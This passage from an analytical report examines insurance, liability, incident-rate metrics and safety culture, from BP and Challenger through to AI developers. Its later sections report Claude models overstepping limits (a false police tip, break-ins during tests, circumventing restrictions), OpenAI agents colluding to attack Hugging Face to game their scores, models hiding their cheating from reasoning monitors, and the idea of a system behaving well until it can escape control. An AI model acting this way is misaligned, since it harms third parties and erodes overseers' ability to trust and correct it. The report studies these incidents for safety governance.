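The studies disagree partly because they compared different things. Moore and Viscusi compared workers' compensation with no workers' compensation. The scheme makes employers pay for injuries and also insures them, so the 20% figure reflects both changes. It shows that making employers pay can save lives even when they are insured, but not that insured employers are safer than those who pay for injuries directly. Cohen and Dehejia came closer to isolating the effect of insurance, because the drivers they studied were already liable before they bought it. Both studies found that liability affects care, since employers took more care when they had to pay more and drivers took less when their liability was reduced.

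The rest of the difference fits the model fairly well. A factory inspector can see a missing machine guard, and a large employer has enough injuries for its record to indicate how safe it is, so its premium responds to its conduct. In the years Cohen and Dehejia studied, car insurers could not watch their customers drive. Directors' insurers could ask more questions, but the people who answer them also choose the insurer.

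A company that uses a chatbot for a narrow task resembles a factory, at least if it lets the insurer inspect the system and its logs. A leading AI developer is harder to classify. An insurer can test its models before release, which it can't do with a board of directors, but the largest losses would be as rare as wrongful convictions and much bigger.

### Trout's test for AI developers

In December 2025, Trout proposed a more systematic way to predict the result. Trout works for AIUC, an insurer that would benefit from rules requiring AI developers to buy cover, though other organisations funded the research. Trout says insurance has a "net regulatory effect" when insurers' efforts to reduce losses outweigh the moral hazard their cover creates. The baseline is what liability, the market and self-interest would achieve without insurance.

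An insurer can't improve on a company that already takes the right amount of care, so Trout begins with reasons why a company might take too little. It may be judgment-proof, or expect the government to rescue it. Its managers may expect to leave before a rare disaster happens, or may treat a very small chance as zero. Competition can also discourage safety research, because the company that pays for the research shares the benefits with its rivals.

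Whether an insurer would do anything about these problems depends on the type of customer, risk and insurer, and on how competitive the insurance market is. Premiums alone are often not enough. A fair premium passes the expected losses back to the developer, so a developer that neglects safety to win a race faces much the same choice as it would without insurance. Insurers have more effect when they impose standards, refuse cover or fund research themselves. American car insurers, for example, jointly fund an institute that crash-tests cars and publishes the ratings.

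Trout expects insurance to help least when the victims are a company's own customers, who can punish it for a dangerous product by leaving, and to help more when a rare catastrophe injures outsiders. By that reasoning, insurance would do little for someone like Scott Winters, who was using ChatGPT, and more for victims of an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

This seems too optimistic about chatbot customers. Trout acknowledges that companies tend to take too little care when buyers can't judge how safe a product is. Few patients can judge medical advice, and users of Claude gave higher ratings to the conversations that risked distorting their view of reality. If customers prefer the harmful product, the market won't correct it, so insurers and courts may have more to contribute than the framework suggests.

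Trout finds little sign that the major frontier AI developers are judgment-proof in the ordinary sense. Trout sees larger problems in the race for market share, safety research that benefits competitors, the damage one developer's disaster would do to the whole industry's reputation, and overconfident founders. Trout would address these with a single specialist insurer that covers only catastrophic risks, ideally a mutual that the developers own together. The plan excludes captive insurers owned by one developer. It would need a law requiring the cover, since developers are unlikely to set it up themselves.

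The list of problems is persuasive, but it is less clear that an insurer would solve them. A mutual has a good reason to share safety research among its members, but those members would also own the insurer, and managers who choose their own monitor have tended to choose a lenient one. Insurers can also go bankrupt. European rules require an insurer to hold enough capital to survive a year with 99.5% confidence, so an insurer could meet that standard and still be unable to pay if the firm with a one in 1,000 chance of causing $10 billion of harm did cause it.

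### Punishing near misses

Law professor Gabriel Weil wants courts to charge developers for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. He notes in *Your AI Breaks It?* that some harms are too large for any company or insurer to pay for. If an AI system killed a million people and each death were valued at $10 million, the damages would be $10 trillion. A developer that would already be bankrupt has no financial reason to care whether the harm doubles.

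Weil proposes that courts hold developers of advanced AI liable even if they had taken reasonable precautions, as the law already does for people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers. When a system caused a modest harm that could easily have become a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the risk the developer had taken.

Weil imagines an AI system recruiting volunteers for a risky drug trial. It struggles to find enough people honestly, and instead of reporting the problem, it manipulates some into joining. Several suffer terrible side effects. Compensation would cover their injuries, and the punitive award would be for releasing a system that would deceive people to reach its goal and might have done far worse harm elsewhere.

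To make a developer feel the full cost of a catastrophe, the near misses must between them carry the bill:

punitive award per near miss = harm from the catastrophe ÷ near misses per catastrophe

With 1,000 near misses for every $10 trillion catastrophe, each award would be $10 billion, which a very large company might be able to pay. With only ten, each award would be $1 trillion, more than any company could pay. Weil acknowledges in *The limits of liability* (2024) that the scheme fails for dangers that give no warning. Those may include the worst ones. Weil notes that a more capable system might behave well until it saw a chance to escape human control, and such a system would produce few near misses for a court to punish.

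American courts would also have to change how they award punitive damages. They normally reserve them for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that awards of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. If the volunteers in the drug trial won $5 million in total, the ruling would suggest a limit of about $45 million, far below the $10 billion the formula requires. Judges would also have to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened. Insurers face the same difficulty, but one that guesses wrong loses its own money and can correct the price the following year.

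Weil's proposal best answers companies that want to pay only after a disaster. In 2024, Anthropic told California lawmakers that it favoured holding companies responsible for "causing actual catastrophes" over enforcing safety rules beforehand. As Weil points out, nobody will be able to sue over human extinction, and a company bankrupted by a catastrophe can't pay for it. Anyone who takes those risks seriously needs a way to make developers pay earlier, or rules that don't depend on payment.

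The proposal does not solve every problem Trout identifies. A developer facing punitive damages would still have little reason to pay for safety research that mainly helps its competitors, so Weil suggests prizes and subsidies for such research. Damages would also do little to restrain governments that use AI. The threat of a $10 billion award might lead developers to hide their near misses.

### Blame that a premium doesn't carry

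In the models so far, a company is one person who weighs costs. In practice, an executive who rushes a launch may be promoted before the first claim arrives, and the shareholders pay the higher premium. On this view, deterrence works best when consequences reach the people who made the decision, and insurance spreads those consequences over everybody else.

Private Law Theory's *Do Civil Rights Remedies Deter Police Misconduct?* explains that police officers don't feel "the personal sting of a money judgment" when their employers pay for them. The law professor Joanna Schwartz found that American employers almost always do pay. Directors' insurance protects managers from shareholder lawsuits in much the same way. This protection is so common that it is hard to measure how much personal liability would deter misconduct, because there are few unprotected officers or managers to compare.

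Losing its reputation or its permission to operate can also hurt a company far more than paying damages. Losing its California permits and regulators' trust hurt Cruise far more than its federal penalties did, and no insurance policy could have restored its credibility.

Insurance and blame can exist together. A surgeon with full malpractice cover still dreads killing a patient, and an insured driver still doesn't want to crash. Some states, including California and New York, also try to preserve the punishment by not allowing wrongdoers to insure against punitive damages. The concern that premiums weaken deterrence is strongest where nobody in the company would feel a loss personally, such as when a model harms strangers whom its developers will never meet.

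Criminal penalties can deter people when financial penalties don't. An executive with $20 million can't pay for $10 billion of harm but can go to prison, and no insurer can serve the sentence instead. Prison is therefore a possible, though crude, answer to the judgment-proof problem. Hundreds of people contribute to a large AI model, and a prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a particular one of them committed a crime. Executives who feared prison for any serious accident might also abandon products that would prevent more deaths than they caused. Criminal law is easier to apply to a lie, like the false report Cruise filed, than to an honest misjudgment about how much testing was enough.

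## What does managing to an incident rate do to safety culture?

Cruise's false report concerned a single collision. Where pay and contracts depend on an injury rate, people have less obvious ways to make a safety record look good, some of which involve no lying. Builders, oil companies and hospitals have decades of experience with injury rates. When staff could report accidents without fear, counting them has helped these organizations learn. But rewarding managers for a low count has tempted some to leave injuries out, and others have taken a low count as proof that a plant was safe.

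### The recordable injury rate

American employers have recorded injuries under a common definition since the 1970s. An injury is "recordable" if, for example, it needs more than first aid or keeps someone from their normal work. The standard measure is the total recordable incident rate:

rate = recordable injuries × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

The total recordable incident rate (TRIR) is the number of recordable injuries per 200,000 hours worked. A hundred full-time employees work about that many hours a year, so the rate is roughly the percentage of workers injured in a year. *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) reports that boards read the rate, clients use it to choose contractors and companies use it to judge managers. The rate gives a cut that needs four stitches the same weight as a death, and it leaves out near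 misses, such as a falling beam that hits nobody.

The rate is also very noisy. Two injuries in a million hours, about a year's work for 500 people, give a rate of 0.4, but the 95% interval for the underlying rate runs from about 0.05 to 1.4.

Suppose a manager runs a site of that size where the true rate is 0.4 and nothing changes from year to year. Chance alone would produce these results:

| Injuries in the year | Reported rate | Chance |
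|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 14% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 27% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 27% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 18% |
| 4 or more | 0.8 or more | 14% |

If the company pays a bonus for a rate of 0.2 or less, the manager has a 41% chance of earning it without doing anything. A year later, still having done nothing, the same manager could face awkward questions about a rate that had doubled or tripled.

Hallowell and colleagues tested the injury rate on 15 years of monthly records from ten construction and energy companies. Their best model correctly predicted a company's rate in only 2% to 4% of trials, and past rates had little predictive value with less than about 100 months of data. A contractor's low rate last year is therefore mostly due to chance, which makes it a poor reason for a client to hire that contractor. The researchers also found no association between a company's injury rate and its deaths, which contradicts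 an old belief in the trade that preventing small injuries prevents fatal ones.

The study reports 3.26 trillion worker hours, which would require about 11 million full-time workers at each company (3.26 billion would be plausible). Deaths are also so rare that ten companies' records could easily fail to show a moderate connection with injuries. The finding that monthly changes are mostly luck doesn't mean that all companies are equally safe. The argument about small numbers doesn't depend on this data, though, and is enough to discredit most yearly bonuses. Hallowell and colleagues accept that the rate can still help compare whole industries over long periods.

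### A good injury rate at BP

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent stack, and its vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring at least 170. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the refinery's bonus plan for 2003 and 2004 had used the recordable injury rate as its only measure of safety.

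At the board's urging, BP set up and paid for an outside panel led by James Baker, a former Secretary of State. The panel distinguished personal safety from process safety, which Rodriguez et al. (2011) explain concerns the chemical processing rather than individual workers' behavior. Wearing gloves and holding the handrail lower the injury rate but don't stop a tower from overflowing.

BP had worked hard on personal safety, and its injury rates had improved. According to the panel's report, which Izundu quotes, the company "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign that process safety was acceptable too. The US Department of Energy (2007), in a summary for its own staff, says that relying on injury data this way created "a false sense of confidence". ISHN reported that a consultant for the panel found BP had failed to learn from near misses at all five of its American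 refineries, not only Texas City.

Five years later, BP was drilling a well in the Gulf of Mexico from the Deepwater Horizon, a rig owned by the contractor Transocean. On 20 April 2010, executives from both companies visited the rig, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day of work. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins, who studied the visit, found that they asked about slips, trips and falls but did not look into a pressure test that was puzzling the crew. The crew had misread the test. That evening the well blew out, and the explosion killed 11 people.

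The following spring, Transocean told its shareholders that it had "an exemplary statistical safety record" in 2010, as measured by its recordable incident rate. It paid its executives safety bonuses, which they gave to a fund for the victims' families after a public outcry. The rate was probably calculated correctly. Nine of the dead worked for Transocean, which had roughly 18,000 workers. If each worker put in 2,000 hours that year, the nine deaths added only 0.05 to the rate, and a modest fall in cuts and sprains elsewhere would offset that.

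BP's and Transocean's numbers may have been accurate, but using them as evidence about explosions was a mistake, because explosions and falls have different causes. *Measuring & Monitoring Safety Performance With High-Energy Control Assessments* (Oguz Erkal and Hallowell, 2023) proposes checking the safeguards directly. An inspector visits a site, lists the hazards with enough energy to kill someone, such as a deep trench, and records how many have a working safeguard. If 18 of 20 do, the score is 90%. This is also a rate, but a manager can calculate it before anyone is hurt, and the inspector can identify the two hazards that still need a working safeguard.

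### Injuries that nobody records

If the site became safer and real injuries fell by half, the manager's chance of a bonus would rise from 41% to 74%. It would rise just as much if injuries stayed the same but supervisors persuaded half of the victims not to report them, and nobody could tell from the rate which had happened.

A company can lower its injury rate without concealing an injury. Exponent (2023), an engineering consultancy, lists "case management" alongside under-reporting among the rate's problems. For example, a company can send a worker with a bad cut to a clinic that will close it with adhesive strips instead of stitches. Unlike stitches, the strips count as first aid, so the injury isn't recorded. In a 2009 survey by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, more than a third of occupational health practitioners said they had been pressured to give inadequate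 treatment to keep an injury from being recorded.

Tahira Probst and colleagues (2008) measured how many injuries went unrecorded on a large construction project. One insurance scheme covered everybody there, so they could compare 38 contractors' official injury logs with medical claims. Contractors with a poor safety climate had left out 81% of the injuries they should have recorded, and even those with a good climate had left out 47%. A client comparing the two groups' official rates could easily have picked the group with the worse safety climate.

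It is harder to show that targets cause the under-reporting. Probst and colleagues compared companies' attitudes to safety, not their bonus schemes. When the Government Accountability Office reviewed the research in 2012, it found only two studies that had tested whether safety incentive programmes reduce reporting, and neither had found an effect. The experts it interviewed believed that programmes based on injury rates discourage workers from reporting. They are probably right, since a worker has an obvious reason to keep quiet about an injury if reporting it would lose the whole crew its prize. The size of the effect is unknown.

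Under-reporting harms learning more than it harms the statistics. A worker who hides a cut hand also hides the broken guard that caused it, and the guard will still be broken on the next shift. Experience-rated insurance also tempts employers to keep injuries off the record, because recorded claims raise their premiums. This doesn't undermine the finding that workers' compensation saved lives, since Moore and Viscusi counted deaths, which are very hard to hide.

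### How a fault becomes normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a slower kind of damage to safety culture in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because hot gas burned through the rubber rings that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets. NASA's engineers had seen damage to these rings since the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. The design did not allow for any damage, but the shuttle had come back safely, and the engineers analysed the problem and decided the damage was small enough to accept. When later flights came back with worse damage, they analysed it again and raised the limit on what they would accept.

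Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She found that people had mostly followed the rules, although she had expected to find managers breaking them to keep to a schedule. Each decision looked reasonable in light of the previous one, and no single flight stood out as the one where somebody should have objected.

A low accident rate can speed up this process because every safe flight looks like evidence that the damage is acceptable. That evidence was weak before Challenger's last launch, the shuttle's 25th, because by the reasoning behind the rule of three, 24 safe flights were compatible with a 12% chance of disaster on each.

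Better counting would have helped, however. The night before the launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer warned that cold weather could stop the rings from sealing. Their managers overruled them, partly because damage had also occurred on a warm day. The presidential commission that investigated the accident later compared all the earlier flights and found heat damage to the rings on all four launched with joints at 63°F or colder, but on only three of the 20 launched at 66°F or warmer. Launch morning was forecast to be far colder than any previous launch. The engineers had looked mainly at the flights with damage, but the pattern became clear when the undamaged flights were included.

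BP's refineries had similar habits. The Baker panel found "toleration of serious deviations from safe operating practices" at all of BP's American refineries, according to Convenience Store News. At Texas City, operators had let the liquid in the tower rise too high during most of the start-ups in the previous five years. None of those start-ups had injured anyone, so they didn't raise the injury rate.

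### The case for counting

Looking for a culprit can leave an organisation just as ignorant of its mistakes. In the 1990s Amy Edmondson studied drug errors in eight hospital units, expecting the best-led teams to make the fewest. They had the highest recorded rates. Her explanation was that nurses in those units talked openly about mistakes, while nurses who feared their managers hid them. If she was right, a hospital that ranked the units by recorded errors would have rewarded those where nurses were most afraid to report. Eight units is a small sample, but other researchers have since repeatedly found that people speak up more when they don't expect to suffer for it.

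The actuarial framing is useful for encouraging people to report errors. If a hospital expects a certain number of mix-ups in every 10,000 doses, a nurse who reports one is providing information about two drugs with similar labels rather than confessing to a personal failing. Aviation's confidential reporting system relies on the same idea. Treating errors as normal so that people report them is different from treating their causes as acceptable, which was NASA's mistake with the space shuttle's O-rings.

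Some conduct deserves punishment, and staff lose faith in a system that excuses everything. "Just culture" is an attempt to decide which conduct to punish. The psychologist James Reason popularised the term in 1997, and David Marx, an engineer and lawyer, turned it into a procedure for hospitals. Under Marx's scheme, a nurse who picks up the wrong one of two similar vials has made a human error, so managers support the nurse and separate the vials. A nurse who skips the barcode scan because the scanner is slow and everybody else skips it has drifted into a risky habit, so managers coach the nurse and fix the scanner. They reserve discipline for recklessness, such as treating patients while drunk. Reason also suggested asking whether a colleague with the same training might well have done the same. If so, punishing the individual is unlikely to prevent a repeat.

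A case in Tennessee shows how hard the line is to draw. In 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, meant to give a patient a sedative but took a paralysing drug from an electronic cabinet, and the patient died. Vaught had overridden the cabinet's safeguards, which nurses at the hospital often did at the time, and had missed a warning printed on the vial's cap. She reported the mistake at once. The hospital did not report it to the state regulator, although the law required it to. A jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide in 2022, and she received three years' probation. People can disagree about how to classify the case, because the override looks like a shared habit but missing the warning looks more like carelessness. Nurses' organisations warned that the conviction would discourage others from admitting mistakes.

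The evidence for just culture is disappointing. Marc Edwards (2018) found that most of the American hospitals he surveyed had adopted it, and concluded that staff were still about as afraid of blame as before. One likely reason is that managers find it easier to adopt the vocabulary than to stop asking who did it. Just culture concerns only how an employer treats its staff, so the patient's family can still demand an explanation and compensation from the hospital, whichever category the nurse's conduct falls into.

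### Claude's tip to the Philadelphia police

AI developers have recently had to decide how to respond to many small failures by their own systems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds. Claude exploited software flaws to run commands on servers, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around tokens or fees to reach restricted data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web-fetching tool. Anderson's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reports that the company calls most of this "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped.

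One of the forms belonged to the Philadelphia police. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out practice tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it came to one about an unsolved murder. It filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the page contained no description of a suspect. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

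According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police then found it in their records, marked as spam and unseen by any detective.

Anthropic judged that the cases it had found so far had "minimal real-world impact". That is true of the tip, but only because the spam filter caught it. If it hadn't, a detective might have spent hours looking for a witness who didn't exist. Under the AI Incident Database's rules, the tip was a near harm.

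The police department called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" and pointed out that unsolved cases involve grieving families. It was objecting to how Anthropic had treated the city, and a low impact rating doesn't answer that objection. Only the police could say whether the false tip had affected an investigation, and they couldn't check until they knew it was false. They found out after 81 days, because Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip and another nine to tell them. The first delay calls for better monitoring and the second for faster notification of the people affected. Nine days is hard to justify when Anthropic only had to contact one police department.

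Anthropic's other responses went further than the amount of harm required. It said it was changing how it trains its models, and it turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". In this case, Anthropic therefore resisted the normalisation that Vaughan described, though it was also under considerable outside pressure by then, after more serious incidents at both OpenAI and Anthropic that summer.

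Just culture would probably protect whoever wrote the model's instructions, because many competent engineers would have forgotten to mention forms. It gives much less protection to the company, which sent an agent to random live websites and took ten weeks to notice what it had done.

### What AI companies count

The more serious incidents at Anthropic show that a rate can mean little when the exposure is badly chosen. In July, the company announced that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during hacking tests that were supposed to be simulations. Someone had mistakenly left the machines connected to the internet. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler puts the count at six affected runs out of 141,006.

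Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, adds a fourth incident. The first search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found while gathering material for METR, the outside organisation investigating the incidents. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. The British government's AI Security Institute had meanwhile been testing Claude Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

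| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 incidents ÷ 481 million transcripts | 1 in 120 million |
| 6 affected runs ÷ 141,006 hacking tests with possible internet access | 1 in 23,500 |
| 9 affected runs ÷ 43 British tests of Mythos 5 | about 1 in 5 |

None of these figures is Claude's rate of misbehaviour. Most of the 481 million transcripts probably came from tasks where the model had no chance to break into anything, while the British tests gave one model ample opportunity and switched off its usual safeguards against hacking. A company could quote the first figure to reassure people, and a critic could quote the last.

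Routine figures have a similar problem when they are given per completion (a single response), because a customer needs the figure per job. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of part of Anthropic's safety documentation for an earlier version of Mythos, reports that monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. An agent may need 500 completions to finish one job. If violations were spread evenly at 0.01%, about 5% of such jobs would contain at least one. The share would be lower if violations clustered in a few difficult jobs, as they may well do.

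Anthropic learned more from reading individual transcripts than anyone could from these rates. In July it blamed infrastructure and operational errors and said the models had reasonably assumed that everything was simulated, as The Decoder reported. By September it had revised that account and concluded that the models tended to disregard evidence that they were on the real internet and were willing to do harm to finish a task. The first diagnosis would have led engineers to fix the network settings, while the second also required them to change the model. Publicly revising an embarrassing account is a good sign about a company's safety culture.

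The network fault was the kind that Oguz Erkal and Hallowell's method is meant to catch. Checking what share of test machines were actually cut off from the internet would have taken little effort and exposed the problem before any model took advantage of it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a step in this direction, an automatic monitor that blocks a model and alerts a person when the model unexpectedly reaches the internet.

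Developers can also damage measurements by training models to score well on them. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), researchers at OpenAI used a second model to read a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating on programming tasks. When they penalised the model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, the signs became rarer, but the model went on cheating without writing down its intentions. Similarly, a construction crew that loses its bonus for reporting injuries reports fewer of them, even though injuries continue.

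Much less evidence exists about the people inside AI companies. The Baker panel interviewed refinery workers and surveyed them about whether they felt able to raise concerns, but no outside body seems to have published anything comparable about a leading AI developer. The public mostly has companies' own reports and complaints from former staff. In 2024, for example, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind said in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. METR's investigation of Anthropic may reveal more, because its terms allow employees to share confidential information. Developers also don't usually disclose whether anyone's pay or promotion depends on an incident rate, so it is unclear how far the experience of oil companies and builders applies to them.

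Until outsiders know more, they should be careful about comparing developers by how many incidents they publish. A company with a long list may have worse models than its rivals, or it may search harder and admit more, like Edmondson's best-led hospital units. Punishing a company for a long list would give others a reason to publish less. California's lawsuit against OpenAI mostly avoids this problem because it partly alleges that the company disclosed too few of its incidents.

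## What happens to rare catastrophes when risk is managed by averages?

A developer's list of incidents, however honest, can't include a disaster that hasn't happened yet. If most of the harm from AI eventually comes from a few very large events, insurers and regulators who work from past averages will usually underestimate the risk.

### How a few losses dominate an average

Some kinds of harm have a natural ceiling. A crushed hand may cost an employer $50,000 or $500,000, but never $10 billion. Losses are heavy-tailed when there is no such ceiling in practice and large losses are only somewhat rarer than small ones. Suppose that a loss ten times as large is ten times as rare:

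| Size of each loss | How often it happens | Average cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 100 times a year | $100 million |
| $10 million | 10 times a year | $100 million |
| $100 million | Once a year | $100 million |
| $1 billion | Once in 10 years | $100 million |
| $10 billion | Once in 100 years | $100 million |

The average cost is $500 million a year. Losses of $1 billion or more account for 40% of it, though only one loss in a thousand is that large. About a third of decades contain no loss of that size, and an insurer looking back over such a decade would estimate the average at around $300 million. If the decade included the $10 billion loss, the estimate would be well above $1 billion. Averages of past losses are therefore usually too low and occasionally far too high.

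The average also depends on losses nobody has seen. If a $100 billion loss is expected once in a thousand years, the true average is $600 million, but another ten years of records would almost certainly not include such a loss. Statisticians describe this pattern with a power law, in which the chance of a loss larger than *x* is proportional to 1/*x*^*α*. In the table, *α* is 1. If *α* were 2, a loss ten times as large would be a hundred times as rare, and the biggest losses would add little to the average. Nobody knows *α* for a new technology, because estimating it well requires a record of large losses.

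One company's record is even less informative. A developer with a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year has a 99% chance of getting through ten years without one. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, those ten clean years rule out only yearly risks above about 26%. The public faces the combined risk from all developers, which for 20 such companies is an 18% chance of at least one catastrophe in the decade.

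Some evidence suggests that AI losses are heavy-tailed. Anthropic's copyright settlement makes up more than 90% of the total in CSIS's list of four AI losses. But CSIS chose the examples to show how widely losses vary, and one of them is a claim against Google rather than a payment.

### One failure, thousands of claims

Insurance works well for losses that happen independently. In Gen Re's hypothetical portfolio of 10,000 cyber policies, 2% of policyholders have an incident in an ordinary year. If the incidents are independent, annual claims will fall between about 170 and 230 in 19 years out of 20, which is steady enough for the insurer to set a price.

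That steadiness disappears when many insured losses have a single cause, which insurers call accumulation. The portfolio's 10,000 customers each pay $15,000 a year, or $150 million in total, and each policy covers up to $2 million. If one shared failure leads to maximum claims on a tenth of the policies, the insurer owes $2 billion, more than 13 years of premiums. Selling another 10,000 policies to customers who depend on the same software wouldn't help, because premiums and losses would both double.

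AI models are a likely source of such failures because thousands of unrelated firms build on the same few. Suppose 5,000 insured firms use one model to check invoices, and an update makes it approve fraudulent ones. If each firm loses $200,000 before anyone notices, the total is $1 billion, though no single claim would trouble an insurer. Kevin Kalinich, an executive at the broker Aon, has said that insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss from one company, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. But they can't price a fault in a widely used model that produces thousands of claims at once.

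Measuring the exposure requires knowing what customers use a model for, not just which of them use it. An outside scan can establish that a company uses Claude but can't easily determine what for, according to *AI Catastrophe Risk* by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, who work for CyberCube, a seller of risk models to insurers. This matters because a failure may not affect every firm that shares the model. A fault in reading invoices wouldn't harm a firm that uses the model to draft advertisements, and some firms could switch to another model within hours. A single failure would therefore probably harm fewer firms than a count of customers suggests, but nobody knows how many fewer.

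Ordinary software has already failed in this way. In June 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, malware that spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world and disabled their computers. Trout puts the insured losses at $3 billion, and a White House assessment put the total damage at about $10 billion. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Trout cites an estimate of $400 million to $1.5 billion in insured losses. Parametrix, which analyses cloud outages for insurers, estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion.

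CSIS says AI differs from cyber risk because a breach at one company doesn't automatically spread to others. These two failures did spread, so the difference is one of degree.

Trout treats both events as evidence that insurers price cyber catastrophes fairly well. Cyber insurers' losses were only 32.4% of premiums in 2017, and neither event led to a sharp rise in prices. But two of NotPetya's biggest victims, the drug company Merck and the food company Mondelez, claimed on property policies. A large part of the loss therefore fell outside cyber insurance, so cyber insurers' low losses that year don't show that they had priced it.

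Cyber catastrophes have so far been milder than predicted. Johansmeyer (2024), in *How Cyber Model Vendors See Their Role*, counts 16 systemic cyber events since 1999, with total losses of about $260 billion after inflation, or roughly $16 billion each on average. The insurance market Lloyd's of London has published a scenario in which an attack on financial services costs $3.5 trillion. Extreme losses may be less likely than insurers fear, or 25 years may be too short a period for one to have occurred.

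### Taking the tail out of the price

Merck claimed about $1.4 billion from its insurers for losses from the NotPetya cyberattack. The insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for acts of war. The New Jersey courts sided with Merck, and the parties settled in January 2024, a day before the state's Supreme Court was due to hear the case.

Insurers have since tightened the wording. Gen Re reports that Lloyd's now requires stand-alone cyber policies in its market to exclude state-backed attacks as well as war, and to set out how to decide whether a state was responsible. Another attack like NotPetya could therefore leave its victims without cover after a dispute over which government was responsible.

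Insurers also typically exclude failures of critical infrastructure from cyber policies. In a 2015 scenario that Trout cites, an attack on the American power grid causes about $1 trillion of economic damage over five years. A business that lost a month's sales in such a blackout might well receive nothing from its policy.

An insurer that covers some catastrophic risk can cap its losses, and Gen Re shows how to do this without knowing any probabilities. If each policy pays at most $100,000 for a failure in shared software, the event that exhausted a tenth of the portfolio would cost the insurer $100 million instead of $2 billion. The insurer would survive to pay ordinary claims, but the 1,000 affected customers would bear the other $1.9 billion of damage.

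The premium then reflects only the losses that remain covered. A $15,000 premium can accurately price ordinary break-ins and include almost nothing for the shared failure. The insurer has little reason to reward a firm for keeping a second AI model as a backup, and the developer whose update could harm 5,000 firms pays nothing in advance for that risk. The recent AI exclusions have the same effect. Low premiums and steady insurance profits are poor evidence that a technology is safe unless one also knows what the policies exclude.

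### The break-in at Hugging Face

Losses are also a poor guide to how much worse an event could have been. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the direct damage was small. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the public models. CSIS wrote that the agents touched no customer data, but *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that they reached five customer datasets, though Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in any software it shipped. An insurer that recorded only the cost might put the break-in in the same category as a laptop theft.

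The agents' behaviour was more alarming than the damage. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway.

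Hugging Face believed that the agents wanted to steal the test solutions, as Insurance Business' *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage* reports. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to understand how the automatic scoring worked. Agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assignment, and some ran experiments that could have cost them their own passing score in order to get information for the group. (METR's investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable.)

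The agents weren't trying to hurt anyone, so the break-in doesn't show that they would choose to cause a disaster. But hundreds of them cooperated to attack another company for a test score, and OpenAI's safeguards didn't prevent it. More capable agents might get past the same safeguards while pursuing a goal that involved serious damage.

In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" and added that it might be the last. It does seem to have been a major warning, but the suggestion that it might be the last is a guess, and warnings have been frequent so far. METR had already documented 44 incidents of misaligned behaviour by AI agents in a report that May, according to Insurance Business.

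OpenAI paused training of its latest models for two weeks to strengthen its research systems. It was responding to the danger, since the actual harm, a few stolen credentials, would hardly have justified the pause.

### Scoring an accident that didn't happen

Nuclear regulators have a method for judging near misses by what they could have become. Two events in the 1970s show why they need it. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and the operators took about 20 minutes to work out what was wrong. The reactor was running at low power and suffered no serious damage. In March 1979, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. That reactor was close to full power, the operators misread the situation for more than two hours, and about half of the core melted.

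The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up a programme in 1979 to identify such precursors. Analysts take the failures that really happened as given, then calculate the chance that all the remaining safeguards would have failed too. Suppose a storm cuts a plant off from the grid and one of its two emergency generators doesn't start. If the other generator fails one time in 50, and a last backup pump fails one time in 20, the score is:

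chance of core damage = 1/50 × 1/20 = 1/1,000

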